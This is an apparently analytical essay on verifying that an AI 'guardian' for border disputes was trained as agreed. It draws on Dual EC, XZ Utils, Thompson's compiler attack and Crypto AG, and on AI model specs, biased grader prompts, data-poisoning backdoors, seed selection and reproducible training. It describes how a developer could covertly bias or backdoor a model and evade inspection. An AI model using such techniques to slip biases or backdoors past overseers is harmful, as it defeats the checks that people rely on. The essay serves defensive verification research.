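A host that only wants to succeed should rig all ten units whenever $d$ is below 90%. If the inspectors would recognise the trick half the time, rigging every unit works half the time. Ordering 100 units instead of ten would cut the chance of success with a single rigged unit to 1%, but rigging all of them would still work half the time. Random selection is therefore a good defence against a host that rigs a few units, but if the host rigs the design, the defence depends on how likely the inspectors are to recognise the trick.

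### Old chips and a neutral manufacturer

Kütt and Glaser try to raise $d$ by making the device so simple that a trick would be hard to hide in it. Their prototype runs on an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s, whose 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern processor. Hobbyists have reconstructed the 6502's complete circuit from photographs, so inspectors could in principle compare a chip with the known design, transistor by transistor.

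The chip's age is the other reason for using it. It is implausible that someone in the 1970s built in a weakness useful against a warhead inspection nobody had yet imagined, and that nobody has found the weakness since. This argument holds only if the chip is as old as it looks. Factories still make the 6502, so a host could commission a doctored one today. Kütt and Glaser plan to study ways to establish a chip's age or to confirm its design with X-ray microscopy. The argument also doesn't cover the two new circuit cards that connect the computer to the radiation detector, although their designs are public.

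Such a primitive machine is sufficient because the task is small. The computer sorts about 262,000 gamma rays into twelve energy bands and compares the counts $M_i$ with the counts $T_i$ from a trusted reference object:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{12} \frac{(M_i - T_i)^2}{T_i}$$

A large value means the objects differ. In 150 measurements of each, the device clearly distinguished a cobalt source from the same source with a little caesium added. Each measurement takes two to three minutes at the count rate expected in an inspection. But the prototype has not measured a warhead, and Kütt and Glaser write that after thirty years of research no system has satisfied both host and inspector.

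The parties might prefer to buy from a neutral manufacturer. Many governments did this when they bought cipher machines from Crypto AG, a Swiss company. *The intelligence coup of the century*, a 2020 Washington Post article by Greg Miller that drew on a classified CIA history, reported that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service had secretly bought the company in 1970. Crypto AG sold machines to more than 120 countries. Friendly governments could get secure models, and others got machines whose output looked random but had patterns that American codebreakers could exploit.

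This was close to the ten-in-ten case. A customer who took several machines apart would have found that they matched each other, and probably the manual as well, because the weakness was in the design. Finding the weakness took mathematical skill that most customers lacked. One of the company's engineers, Peter Frutiger, apparently fixed it in Syria's machines without permission, and the company fired him in 1977 after the Americans complained that they could no longer read Syrian messages. The case suggests that handing the guardian to a neutral developer would not be enough for B and C. They would also need to know who owns the developer and have people who could recognise a bad design.

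### One honest participant

Unlike Crypto AG's customers, users of the cryptocurrency Zcash don't need to trust any particular maker. Zcash hides payment details and relies on mathematical proofs that the payments are valid. Everyone makes and checks those proofs using a set of public numbers derived from a secret, and anyone who learned the secret could counterfeit coins. In 2016 six people generated the public numbers together in a ceremony, each using their own secret share. Electric Coin Company's *The Design of the Ceremony* explains that nobody can reconstruct the whole secret if at least one of the six deleted their share.

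Willems, in *trusted setup*, sets out the mathematics in a general form. Each participant $i$ picks a random number $\tau_i$, and the secret is the product of them all:

$$\tau = \tau_1 \tau_2 \cdots \tau_n$$

Nobody computes $\tau$ itself. The first participant takes a public starting point $G$ on a certain kind of curve and publishes $[\tau_1]G$, which means $G$ added to itself $\tau_1$ times. The second does the same to that result with $\tau_2$, and so on, and each participant checks the previous one's work. Computing these points is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from a published point to the number used to produce it.

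One honest participant is enough because a single random factor makes the whole product random. As with the split key, the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime. Suppose the prime is just 7, and the dishonest participants pool their numbers and get a product of 3. The honest participant's number could be anything from 1 to 6, which would make the full product 3, 6, 2, 5, 1 or 4. Each value comes up once, so knowing the 3 doesn't help the others work out the full product.

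The six also did the secret calculations on newly bought computers that had never been online, and moved messages on write-once discs so that a later investigator could look for signs of an attack. One of them, the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd, had been sceptical of the ceremony. Electric Coin Company admits that it can't prove to outsiders that the six did not collude. But outsiders can ask to join the next ceremony, and the company's *Improved zk-SNARK Multi-party Computation Protocol* describes a later version that allows any number of participants. Someone who takes part and deletes their own share doesn't have to trust the others to delete theirs.

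### What carries over to a trained model

B and C could use some of these methods for the systems around the guardian. An information barrier might ease the conflict over A's secret training code. A short program could compare the files on the training machines with the ones the reviewers approved, and report only whether they match. Engineers from all three blocs could design the program together and read every line.

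The parties can't check the guardian itself by taking it apart, because they would find only its weights and have no reference diagram to compare them with. Unlike the 6502, the guardian couldn't do its job if it were a million times simpler.

Random selection among copies of the guardian doesn't help either, because they all have the same weights, so if one is biased, all are. It can help with the fourth claim, because A might load different weights onto one server out of ten, and inspectors can easily compare the files. A could also train ten guardians separately and let B and C draw one. That would make doctoring a single run riskier for A if inspectors could recognise a doctored model, but a biased grader would affect all ten.

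The Zcash ceremony has the property B would most want, because B could then rely on its own honesty. An equivalent exists in theory for the third claim. Cryptographers have general methods that let several parties carry out any agreed computation together, with a single honest participant able to detect a departure from it. These methods are far too slow to train a large language model, and they would not correct a bias in the agreed recipe.

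No known method gives the same protection for what the model learns. Zcash needed a number that nobody knew, and any random number would do. The blocs can choose the random seeds for training in much the same way, but the guardian's weights have to be fair, and an honest contribution from B does not make A's contribution fair. Training adds up many small updates, so B's good examples do not cancel A's bad ones the way one random factor makes a whole product random. In the Anthropic experiment with 250 malicious documents, the backdoor survived even though the rest of the training data was clean.

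The blocs could each compute every update from their own data, then use the median of the three values for each weight. If only A cheats, it can't push a weight outside the range between B's value and C's. But it can push in the same direction within that range at every step, which may be enough to give the AI a slight bias in close cases. Two dishonest blocs working together could set each weight to any value.

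Requiring every bloc to sign each change is closer to the Zcash ceremony, since any one bloc can stop a biased grader by refusing. But an honest reviewer has to recognise the bias, while an honest participant in the ceremony only had to pick a random number and delete it.

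## Does drafting the specification in public keep the builders from biasing it?

Thousands of people looking for a bias are more likely to find it than three engineers are, and the specification is the easiest part of a guardian to show to that many people. It is written in ordinary language, and reading it wouldn't help anyone copy the weights. Two leading AI companies already publish their specifications.

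### How companies write specifications now

OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, first appeared in 2024. It ranks instructions by who gives them, so that a few hard rules override what developers and users ask for. It also uses short examples to show how the rules apply. In one, a model should write a business plan for a tobacco company without first asking the user to justify the venture.

According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can comment on the text or propose a change, dozens have contributed wording, and a group from across the company approves the final version. Outsiders can send feedback, and OpenAI credits them with many changes, but they have no vote on the final version.

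OpenAI keeps a public archive of every version of its specification released since a major revision in February 2025. For a suspicious reader, the archive is more useful than the announcements. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list the main changes in the update of 18 August 2026, such as clearer guidance on teenagers and on false premises, and then mention "a few other small changes and copy edits". That's normal for a chatbot update, but in a guardian's specification, one of the small changes could be the exemption for customary defensive measures, and B would find it only by comparing the two versions line by line.

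Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude in January 2026. It mostly explains the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants and contains relatively few fixed rules. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses the text directly in training, to produce synthetic data and to rank responses. The licence lets anyone copy and rewrite the text, but Anthropic decides which version it uses to train Claude. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) applies only to the company's mainline, general-access models, and some specialised models don't fully fit it. A guardian would be highly specialised, so B would first have to find out whether the published text applied to it.

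### Asking the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a San Francisco organisation, tried letting the public write a constitution for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults used a website called Polis to propose rules and vote on each other's proposals. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and statements they considered irrelevant or offensive, which left 275.

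To choose among these, the researchers sorted the participants into groups with similar opinions, estimated the share of each group $g$ that would agree with a statement $s$, and multiplied the shares:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

Group-aware consensus (GAC) multiplies together the shares of each group that support a statement. The votes produced two groups and the cut-off was 0.723, so a statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would have scored 0.72 and just missed it. Multiplying protects minorities better than a simple majority would, though *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of majority rule. If three equally large blocs support a clause by 95%, 95% and 20%, it has 70% support overall but scores only 0.18. B and C would have to insist that the groups are the blocs themselves, since an algorithm that clusters people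 by their votes might group them differently.

The researchers also made several choices themselves. They wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, set the cut-off for including statements so that the public constitution would contain 95 ideas, as many as Anthropic's own, and reworded each statement as an instruction beginning "Choose the response that". They published their data and code, so outsiders can at least check the selection.

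They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model with the public constitution showed less bias in all nine social categories of a standard test and did about equally well on language and maths. That's encouraging, but Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution. They also let the model decide what to do when principles conflict, and most of a guardian's hard cases would be such conflicts.

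For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI instead had about 1,000 people in 19 countries each rank four possible responses to between 5 and 20 prompts. An AI model then read the Model Spec and ranked the same responses, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposals, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. Nobody asked the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

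OpenAI acknowledges that the prompts it selected shaped the feedback, and that another ranking model might have read the Model Spec differently. Both problems would be worse for a guardian. If one dispute in five were about a border, a guardian could agree with the public on 80% of disputes and still be wrong on every one about the border. If A selected the disputes, it could leave out any about drones. The public would probably notice an unpopular principle, but could miss the clause on customary defensive measures as easily as a programmer could.

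### A constant that nobody explained

Experts noticed the flaw in Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC), but for years their discovery made little difference. Dual EC is an algorithm that turns a small amount of true randomness into a long series of numbers that should be unpredictable. Computers use such numbers as secret keys, so anyone who can predict them can read messages encrypted with them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published Dual EC in June 2006 as one of four recommended algorithms.

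The algorithm uses two fixed points, $P$ and $Q$, on the same general kind of curve as the Zcash ceremony. It keeps a secret number $s$. In each round it outputs $r$ and replaces $s$ with $s'$, where $x(\cdot)$ means the first coordinate of a point:

$$r = x(sQ), \qquad s' = x(sP)$$

Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number $d$ such that $P = dQ$. From one output they can recover the point $sQ$. Multiplying it by $d$ gives $d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP$, whose first coordinate is the next secret number. They can then predict every later output. The real algorithm drops 16 bits of each output, but that only leaves them up to 65,536 possibilities to try. Nobody else has a practical way to work out $d$.

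So everyone's security depended on where $Q$ came from, and the standard didn't explain that. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) recounts that in October 2004 John Kelsey, one of the standard's two named authors, asked a colleague, Don Johnson, about the origin of $Q$. Johnson replied that it was essentially the public key for some random private key. Anyone who has that private key can use the back door. Johnson added that there was a safer way to generate $Q$, but that the National Security Agency (NSA) had "kyboshed this idea" and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly.

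Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported the weakness to an American standards committee in 2005. NIST added an appendix on how users could generate their own points, but advised them not to, and products that used their own points could not get certified. In spring 2006, researchers in Norway and the Netherlands pointed out a separate flaw, that the output was measurably biased, but NIST published the algorithm without fixing it.

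In August 2007 Ferguson and Dan Shumow explained the possible back door at a large cryptography conference. NIST declined to withdraw the algorithm because it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers. The company RSA Security used Dual EC by default in its software library, and Reuters later reported that the NSA had paid it $10 million to do so. NIST advised against the algorithm only in September 2013, after newspapers had reported on leaked NSA documents. NIST (2014) removed it from a draft revision the following April, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence. The final revision came out in June 2015, nearly eight years after the public warning.

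Nobody has shown publicly that the NSA kept $d$. Richard George, a former NSA technical director, said in 2014 that the agency wanted its own parameters in the standard only so that it could use them, and that others could use any they liked. The certification rule makes his account hard to accept. The back door would have worked. When Bernstein and other researchers replaced the standard's points with ones whose $d$ they knew, they needed less than three seconds to break a connection that used one version of RSA's library.

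### Giving a reason for every free choice

Every free choice in a standard needs a stated reason, and a guardian's specification would contain many. Suppose it requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves armed drones within 30 kilometres of a border. If A's bases are 35 kilometres from the border and B's are 20, the rule burdens B far more than A. B should ask why the distance isn't 40 kilometres, which would cover both sides' bases.

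A stated reason for a design choice may still not be enough. In March 2007 NIST changed Dual EC, officially to limit the damage if someone stole the algorithm's internal state. The change also made the back door work again when users had mixed in fresh randomness. A simpler and more efficient change would have met the official purpose. Reviewers therefore need to ask whether the stated reason favours the chosen design over the alternatives.

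A could also pick the version that favors it and justify each choice afterward. If the specification contains ten free choices with four defensible options each, there are $4^{10}$ versions, or about a million. A can test them all against its own military plans and propose the one that suits it best, with a respectable argument for every number. In cryptography, *How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2014) similarly argues that the difficulty of finding a sabotaged curve depends on the public's criteria for accepting curves. The blocs could make A's search harder by agreeing on the reason for each number before anyone proposes one, or by drawing lots among the options that all three accept.

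Two other procedures would have helped with Dual EC. The drafters should keep a version history that records who wrote each passage. NIST's published documents from the time do not appear to have identified the NSA as the source of the algorithm. The drafters should also publish objections and answer them. NIST's later compilation of public comments left out both papers on the biased output. In the rules it adopted after the affair, NIST (2016) commits to documenting provenance and reporting how it has dealt with comments.

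Those rules also allow competitions, which would suit a guardian well. If B and C each write their own clause on border exercises, they can see what A's version leaves out. Each bloc should then have a veto in the vote on the final text, since even a two-thirds majority could leave one bloc out. But a vote doesn't replace expertise. In 2003, 19 of the 24 countries voting on an international standard for random numbers approved a draft without Dual EC. The US objected to the whole document and supplied a 153-page replacement, and the standard published in 2005 included Dual EC.

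Finally, the blocs should agree on test cases before training starts. They might write 200 disputes and have lawyers from each bloc decide them separately, using only the specification. Wherever the lawyers disagree, the specification leaves the question open, and the blocs can fix that much more easily before any of them has a guardian that rules in its favour.

### The layers beneath the text

Suppose B and C win every argument about the wording. A's engineers still have to turn the text into training, and they can do this in several ways:

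- They can hire people to compare rulings, and give these raters written instructions on what to prefer.
- They can give an AI grader a prompt that contains part of the specification, and have it choose between rulings.
- They can write example dialogues for the guardian to imitate.
- They can train a reward model, which learns from the choices of raters or graders to predict which ruling they would prefer, and then scores far more rulings than people could read.

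*Alignment as Jurisprudence* counts it as an advantage of constitutions that people can read and debate them, unlike the opaque choices of crowdworkers. But someone still has to write the grader's prompt. Say the agreed clause forbids any community to attack another "or prepare to". A community in A moves forty armed drones to within five kilometres of the border with B. It gives no notice, and nobody finds any orders to attack. Here is one possible prompt:

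> Choose the ruling that applies the clause more accurately. A community is preparing an attack if evidence such as orders or lists of targets shows that it intends to use force.

And here is another:

> Choose the ruling that applies the clause more accurately. A community is preparing an attack if it could attack within 24 hours from its new positions and has given no notice of an exercise.

A grader with the prompt about intentions will rate "no breach" higher, while one with the prompt about readiness will rate "breach" higher. A lawyer could defend either reading of the clause. But if A keeps its military orders secret and B's parliament publishes B's, the prompt about intentions favours A in nearly every case, even though it names neither side.

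Even a slight lean at this level can become a consistent one in the finished guardian. Reward models commonly assume that the chance of a rater preferring ruling $a$ to ruling $b$ depends on the difference between their scores:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

If raters prefer "no breach" 60% of the time, its score will be higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.4. If training on these scores continues long enough without any constraint, the guardian will choose "no breach" almost every time, even though four in ten raters disagreed.

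OpenAI describes the Model Spec as "an interface, not an implementation", and leaves out the exact training recipe and some internal policy distinctions. This makes sense for a document meant to be read by people. For a guardian, though, the omitted details would determine what "prepare to" means.

### Where models read the same text differently

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, measured how much room specifications leave for interpretation. They took pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had AI models write requests that forced a choice between the two, such as a request for a punchy promise to a company's board that left out every caveat. This produced more than 410,000 scenarios, from which they selected a varied set of 300,000.

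Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded to the scenarios, and another model scored each response from 0 to 6 by how strongly it favoured each value. At least two models differed significantly in more than 220,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged in more than 70,000. These figures don't measure how often models disagree in ordinary use, because Zhang and colleagues designed the scenarios to be difficult. Models from different companies also follow different specifications.

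The comparison among five OpenAI models, which share the Model Spec, is more relevant. Three AI graders read the Model Spec and judged the answers by majority vote. They flagged all five models' answers as violations or unclear cases in 1.1% of random scenarios and in 5.1% of scenarios where the five models disagreed strongly. Zhang and colleagues examined such cases and found principles that contradicted each other or that reasonable readers could interpret differently.

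The graders themselves often disagreed. Any two of them reached the same verdict about 72% of the time on average. They flagged about 40% of answers overall, and two graders who did so at random would agree about 52% of the time. A standard measure called kappa gives the share of the possible improvement over chance that the graders achieved:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.72 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} \approx 0.42$$

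A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement. In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One grader accepted the model's answer because nothing in it was false, and another rejected it because leaving out established theories made it inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to differences in interpretation rather than mistakes. The models date from 2025. Newer ones may apply rules more consistently, but better reasoning alone won't settle whether an omission counts as a falsehood.

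B and C could use the same method on a draft. Each bloc's own model would rule on thousands of invented border disputes, and the drafters would add a definition or a test case wherever the models disagreed. This wouldn't catch a clause that every model reads in A's favour. Models can also agree with each other without following the text. For example, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although Zhang and colleagues think the Model Spec, including its tobacco example, required them to write it.

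Public drafting can therefore give B and C good evidence for the first claim, that the specification is what they agreed. It supports the second claim, that the recipe implements the specification, only if they can also read the rater instructions, grader prompts and example disputes, and examine the reward model. It gives them no evidence about whether A followed the recipe or which weights are on the servers. Nor does it show what the guardian pursues, because even faithful training on a good specification can generalise in unintended ways.

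### Would publication help people cheat?

The more of the specification the blocs publish, the easier the rules are to game. If everyone knows that the guardian looks for drones that could attack within 24 hours, a community can keep its drones 25 hours away.

A built the guardian and would know about the 24-hour threshold anyway, so keeping it secret would leave A as the only bloc that could exploit it. If the threshold is public, B can see A's drones waiting just outside it and ask for an amendment. Honest communities also need to know what the rule requires of them.

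A secret specification might leak anyway. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, reports that in late 2025 a user named Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values. Anthropic confirmed that it had used the document in training, but did not officially publish the constitution until January. Many people would have the chance to try the same thing with a guardian that hears cases from three blocs.

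The objection is stronger for the test cases. If A sees all of them before training, it can teach the guardian to decide those correctly and favour A elsewhere. Each bloc could therefore publish some of its cases and keep the rest sealed until A has finished training. It would publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the sealed cases in advance so that it couldn't change them later. The blocs could also keep the details of how the guardian detects forged evidence from the public while sharing them with each other's reviewers, because publishing them would help forgers more than it would help B's citizens.

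## Can a second party repeat the training and get the same model?

B's engineers could agree with every line of the recipe and still not know whether A's machines ran it. The most direct check is to run the recipe again on machines that B controls and compare the two sets of weights. A similar check works quite well for ordinary software, although programmers took decades to learn what can go wrong.

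### Rebuilding software

People write programs as source code, which other programmers can read. A program called a compiler translates it into machine code, which the computer runs and almost nobody reads. Users who download the machine code have to trust that it came from the published source.

Reproducible builds remove most of the need for that trust. Two people who compile the same source normally get slightly different files, because the compiler may store the time, the name of a folder, or a list of files in whatever order the disk returned them. Projects such as Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, have spent years removing these differences. Once the differences are gone, anyone can compile the source and check whether the result has the same cryptographic fingerprint as the official file.

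However, everyone who checks may be using the same compromised compiler. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described this attack in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He changed a compiler so that whenever it compiled the login program, it added a password of his own. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this. But people usually compile a new version of a compiler with the old one, so Thompson made his compiler recognise its own source and insert both changes into the new version. He could then delete them from the source. Both programs' source code was then clean, but every new version of the compiler still added the password.

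In 2005 the computer scientist David A. Wheeler published a way to detect this, called diverse double-compiling. Suppose B has A's compiler and the source code that A claims it was compiled from.

1. B compiles the source with an unrelated compiler. The machine code will look different from A's, because the unrelated compiler translates differently, but the program should behave as the source specifies.
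2. B uses this new program to compile the same source again.
3. B compares the result with A's compiler. If A made its compiler by compiling that source with itself, the two files should be identical, since two programs that behave the same way translated the same text.

A hidden change shows up as a difference unless the unrelated compiler contains the same change. B only has to know that nobody has put the same hidden change in both compilers, not that the unrelated one is free of hidden changes.

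### The files that nobody compared

Even a perfect rebuild can start from the wrong files. In early 2024 someone using the name Jia Tan, who had spent about two years earning the maintainers' trust, released two new versions of XZ Utils, a compression tool found in most versions of Linux. Reviewers read the code in a public repository, but Linux distributors often compile from a separate release archive. Jia Tan's archive contained a build script that did not match the repository. The script pulled hidden machine code out of two test files and added it to the finished program. On some systems, this would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on servers that accept remote logins. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the back door in March because logins were taking about half a second longer than they should.

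Anyone who rebuilt XZ from the archive would have got the same compromised program, so the fingerprints would have matched. Comparing the archive with the repository would have exposed the script. The two test files were in the repository all along, but anyone reading them would have taken them for deliberately damaged samples of compressed data. A guardian's training data would contain millions of files that nobody reads.

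A should therefore publish a manifest that lists the fingerprint of every data file, program and setting, and all three blocs should sign it. B can then check that the files it uses for its repeat are the ones its reviewers approved. A signature shows that whoever held the key vouched for the list and that nobody has changed it since. The files may still be harmful, as they were when Jia Tan signed the backdoored XZ releases with a valid key. The signature also does not show that the signer read the files or that A's machines used them and nothing else.

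### Why the same recipe gives different weights

Training gives different results even on honest machines, because computers round. A common format called FP16 stores each number in 16 bits. The largest number it can hold is 65,504, and near that value it can store only every 32nd whole number. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, use it to add three numbers in two different orders:

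$$(65504 + (-65504)) + 1 = 1$$
$$65504 + ((-65504) + 1) = 0$$

In the second line, the computer can't store −65,503, so it rounds to −65,504 and the 1 disappears.

Training consists mostly of very long sums, which chips speed up by splitting each one among thousands of small processors. The split depends on the type of chip, the number of chips and the software version. Some software also adds the partial results in whatever order they arrive, which can change from one run to the next. Badash and colleagues multiplied the same two short lists of numbers on two NVIDIA chips and got 0 on one and 0.0020 on the other.

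Such differences slightly change the weights from which the next training step starts. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took a released model with about a billion weights and repeated its pre-training twice with the same code, data, random seed and starting weights. They then gave all the models the same safety training and measured how often each one refused 3,212 prompts designed to get round that training.

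Models that shared a single pre-training run refused nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.985, compared with 0.814 for models from runs with different seeds. Repeating the run with the same seed raised the correlation only to 0.844, so repeating the training honestly produced a model barely more like the original than changing the seed did. Even the two repeats, which ran on the same type of hardware, were hardly closer to each other.

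These results concern jailbreaks in much smaller models, so they may not carry over to a guardian that judges border disputes. But if guardians vary in a similar way on close cases, B can't conclude much from one inexact repeat. Even if A was honest, there is about a 50% chance that B's copy would side with A less often than A's guardian does. If B trained 19 copies, the chance that an honest A's guardian would favour A more than every copy did would be only 1 in 20, but B would have to pay for 19 training runs, whereas one is enough if the arithmetic repeats exactly.

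### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which graders score the model's answers, is even harder to repeat. The answers themselves become training data, and a tiny rounding difference that changes one word can change everything the model writes after it. Many worker processes produce answers at the same time, and the trainer may use whichever arrive first. If the model can search the web during training, the same search may return a different page when the training is repeated.

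Developers also tend to use one program to generate answers and another to train on them, and the two calculate different probabilities for the same text. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) presents a method for making those probabilities identical, bit for bit. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) credits the team behind SGLang, a program for running language models, with extending exact repetition to the whole reinforcement-learning process.

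The blocs could avoid some of these problems by keeping the guardian's training simple. Its practice disputes can be fixed files, and its AI graders can be models whose weights are in the manifest. A can log all the graders' answers in the order they arrived. B can then use the same order and recompute the answers to check that A didn't write any of them by hand. If the training uses a web page, B can reuse the copy that A saved, but can't check that it matches what was on the page.

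### Making the arithmetic repeat exactly

The simplest remedy is to make the software add in a fixed order. *DASH* (2026) describes this as increasingly standard in industry, even though it can slow attention, the part of a model that relates each token to the others, by up to 37.9%. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek made the entire training system for its V4 model deterministic. But a system can be deterministic and still give different results on different types of machine, and B may own different chips.

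*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes software that fixes the order of addition and the rounding rules across several types of chip. Where the chips behave differently, the software makes them all match the least capable one. For example, Apple's graphics chips replace extremely small numbers with zero, so the software makes NVIDIA's chips do the same. Chips from different makers also generate different random numbers from the same seed, so the software computes each number directly from the seed and a position in the sequence. The team used this software to train a small language model and published the data, the code, a fingerprint of every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps.

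*CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method meant to avoid the rounding. If the format in the example above could represent −65,503 exactly, both lines would give 1 and the order would not matter. The method uses very coarse 4-bit numbers, whose products chips can usually add without rounding. A quick test identifies many of the sums that are certain to need no rounding, and the software computes the rest exactly by a slower method.

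*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes an older method, in which the trainer calculates with extra digits and then rounds, so that small differences between chips usually vanish. For instance, 7.1998 and 7.2001 both become 7 when rounded to whole numbers. But 7.4999 and 7.5001 become 7 and 8, so when a value is close to a rounding boundary, the trainer records which way it rounded and the auditor rounds the same way. Badash and colleagues object that these records take up a lot of storage.

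Hawkeye doesn't require the trainer to change anything. Badash and colleagues ran sums on NVIDIA chips designed to reveal how each type adds, then wrote programs that imitate the chips on an ordinary processor. For example, one generation adds eight products to a running total and then adds eight more, while a later one adds all sixteen at once. The imitation matched the chips in all 100,000 random tests, but they left applying it to a whole model for future work.

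Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, imitated a whole model bit for bit, but only while it was answering, not training. An auditor doing this needs to know the type of chip, the exact weights, how the work was divided among chips, the software versions and how many requests the chips processed together. Training is harder to imitate because its software more often adds partial results in the order they arrive.

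| Source | What matched bit for bit | Largest test | Cost to the trainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava, Arora and Boneh | Training on three types of NVIDIA chip | 117 million weights | Storage for the rounding log |
| Donaghy and colleagues | Training steps repeated after restarts | 1.61 billion weights, in a run of 80,957 steps | Training 5.2 to 6.8 times slower |
| Rhyner and colleagues | Training on AMD and NVIDIA chips | 8 billion weights, 200 steps | Steps 11.8% to 60.5% longer with larger inputs |
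| Badash and colleagues | Single matrix multiplications | Tables of 4,096 × 4,096 numbers | None |
| Cankaya | Answers from a finished model | 4 billion weights | A record of the settings |

All of these tests are much smaller than a full training run of a frontier model. The 8-billion-weight result is promising because it covers chips from two makers, but 200 steps is a tiny part of a normal run. Imitating chips on ordinary processors is far too slow for a full repeat. One of the multiplications in the table takes 41 to 53 seconds. At that speed, one computer would need roughly 40,000 years to repeat the training of OPEN-1B. Imitation could still help to check individual steps, or to confirm that a particular ruling came from the agreed weights, which is part of the fourth claim.

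B could also accept approximate matches, as Yao, Su and colleagues (2026) propose in *TAO*, but *ReplayAudit* (2026) warns that this tolerance lets an adversary shift a model little by little.

### Has anyone repeated an open model?

OLMo (Allen Institute for AI), Marin (an open community project) and Apertus (Swiss public institutions) all come with their training data and recipes as well as their weights. Yet Donaghy and colleagues say that outsiders who follow these recipes would end up with slightly different weights, and there seems to be no public report of anyone reproducing one of the three exactly.

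The model that Chang and colleagues retrained also came from the Allen Institute. They had its code, data, seed and starting weights, which is about as much as an outsider could ask for, but their copies still diverged. To prevent this, A has to choose repeatable arithmetic before training begins, because publishing more files afterwards can't fix it.

OPEN-1B was built so that a second party could repeat its training and get the same model. Its developers provide a tool that replays single steps on an ordinary computer. They hope that volunteers will together cover the whole run, but they report no completed outside audit. A full repeat wouldn't be especially expensive. At the speed Donaghy and colleagues measured, a server with eight of the same chips could do it in about 116 days. This assumes that the result does not depend on the number of chips. Donaghy and colleagues claim that it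 doesn't, but Rhyner and colleagues point out that Donaghy's team reports no replay on a different number.

### Who could afford a repeat?

A full repeat doubles the computation, and repeatable arithmetic makes both runs slower. With the overheads in the table, A and B together would need 10 to 14 times as much computing time as one ordinary run if they used the OPEN-1B software, or about 2.2 to 3.2 times with CertiSum. These overheads may fall quickly. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* describes how engineers at SGLang reworked one method for repeatable answers and reduced its loss of speed from 61.5% to about 34%.

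B also needs its own cluster. Few states or companies have one large enough to train a frontier model, and renting A's would leave A in charge of the machines. But the guardian might not have to be a frontier model, so the blocs could choose one small enough for B to train on its own cluster. If B repeats the training alongside A, they can compare fingerprints every day and investigate the first mismatch while A's run is still going.

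Thompson's problem returns if B buys its chips from a company in A's territory. The chips in both clusters could contain the same backdoor, and the weights would still match. B's best defence, which resembles diverse double-compiling, is to repeat the run on chips from an unrelated maker, with software that its own engineers compiled. Rhyner and colleagues have shown that this is possible in principle, at least for 200 steps.

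A will probably mind the loss of secrecy most. To repeat the training, B needs all the data and code, and it ends up with a complete copy of the guardian. The information barrier described earlier doesn't help, because B has to run A's files, not just compare them. The blocs could put B's cluster in a sealed building with inspectors from A.

### What a match would prove

If B trusts its own machines and gets exactly the same weights as A, it has very strong evidence for the third claim, that the run followed the recipe and nothing else. B doesn't need to know what happened in A's data centre, because an unlisted file or a doctored checkpoint would almost certainly have changed at least one weight. B also has a fingerprint of the right weights, which it can compare with the files on the guardian's servers. C can rely on the match only if it believes A and B didn't cheat together.

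A can still cheat while following the recipe if it chooses the random seed. Suppose the share of close cases that a guardian decides for A varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If A secretly trains 100 guardians with different seeds and declares the seed of the one that favors it most, it can expect to gain about 7.5 points, and B's repeat will match exactly. A would probably have to repeat the expensive pre-training for each guardian, because models that shared a pre-training run behaved very much alike in the experiment by Chang and colleagues. The blocs can prevent this cheating by drawing the seed together after everyone has signed the manifest.

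Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that exact replay doesn't remove biases from a model. If A's engineers slanted the example disputes in the declared recipe, B will train on the same disputes and get the same biased guardian, bit for bit.

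## Can a developer prove how a model was trained without a full repeat?

To repeat the full training run, B would need a second cluster and would end up with a copy of everything A wanted to keep secret. B could avoid most of the computation by repeating only a few steps, as long as A has kept a record that ties those steps to the finished guardian. Researchers have been designing such records since at least 2021, though mostly to address concerns quite different from B's.

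### Saving the path

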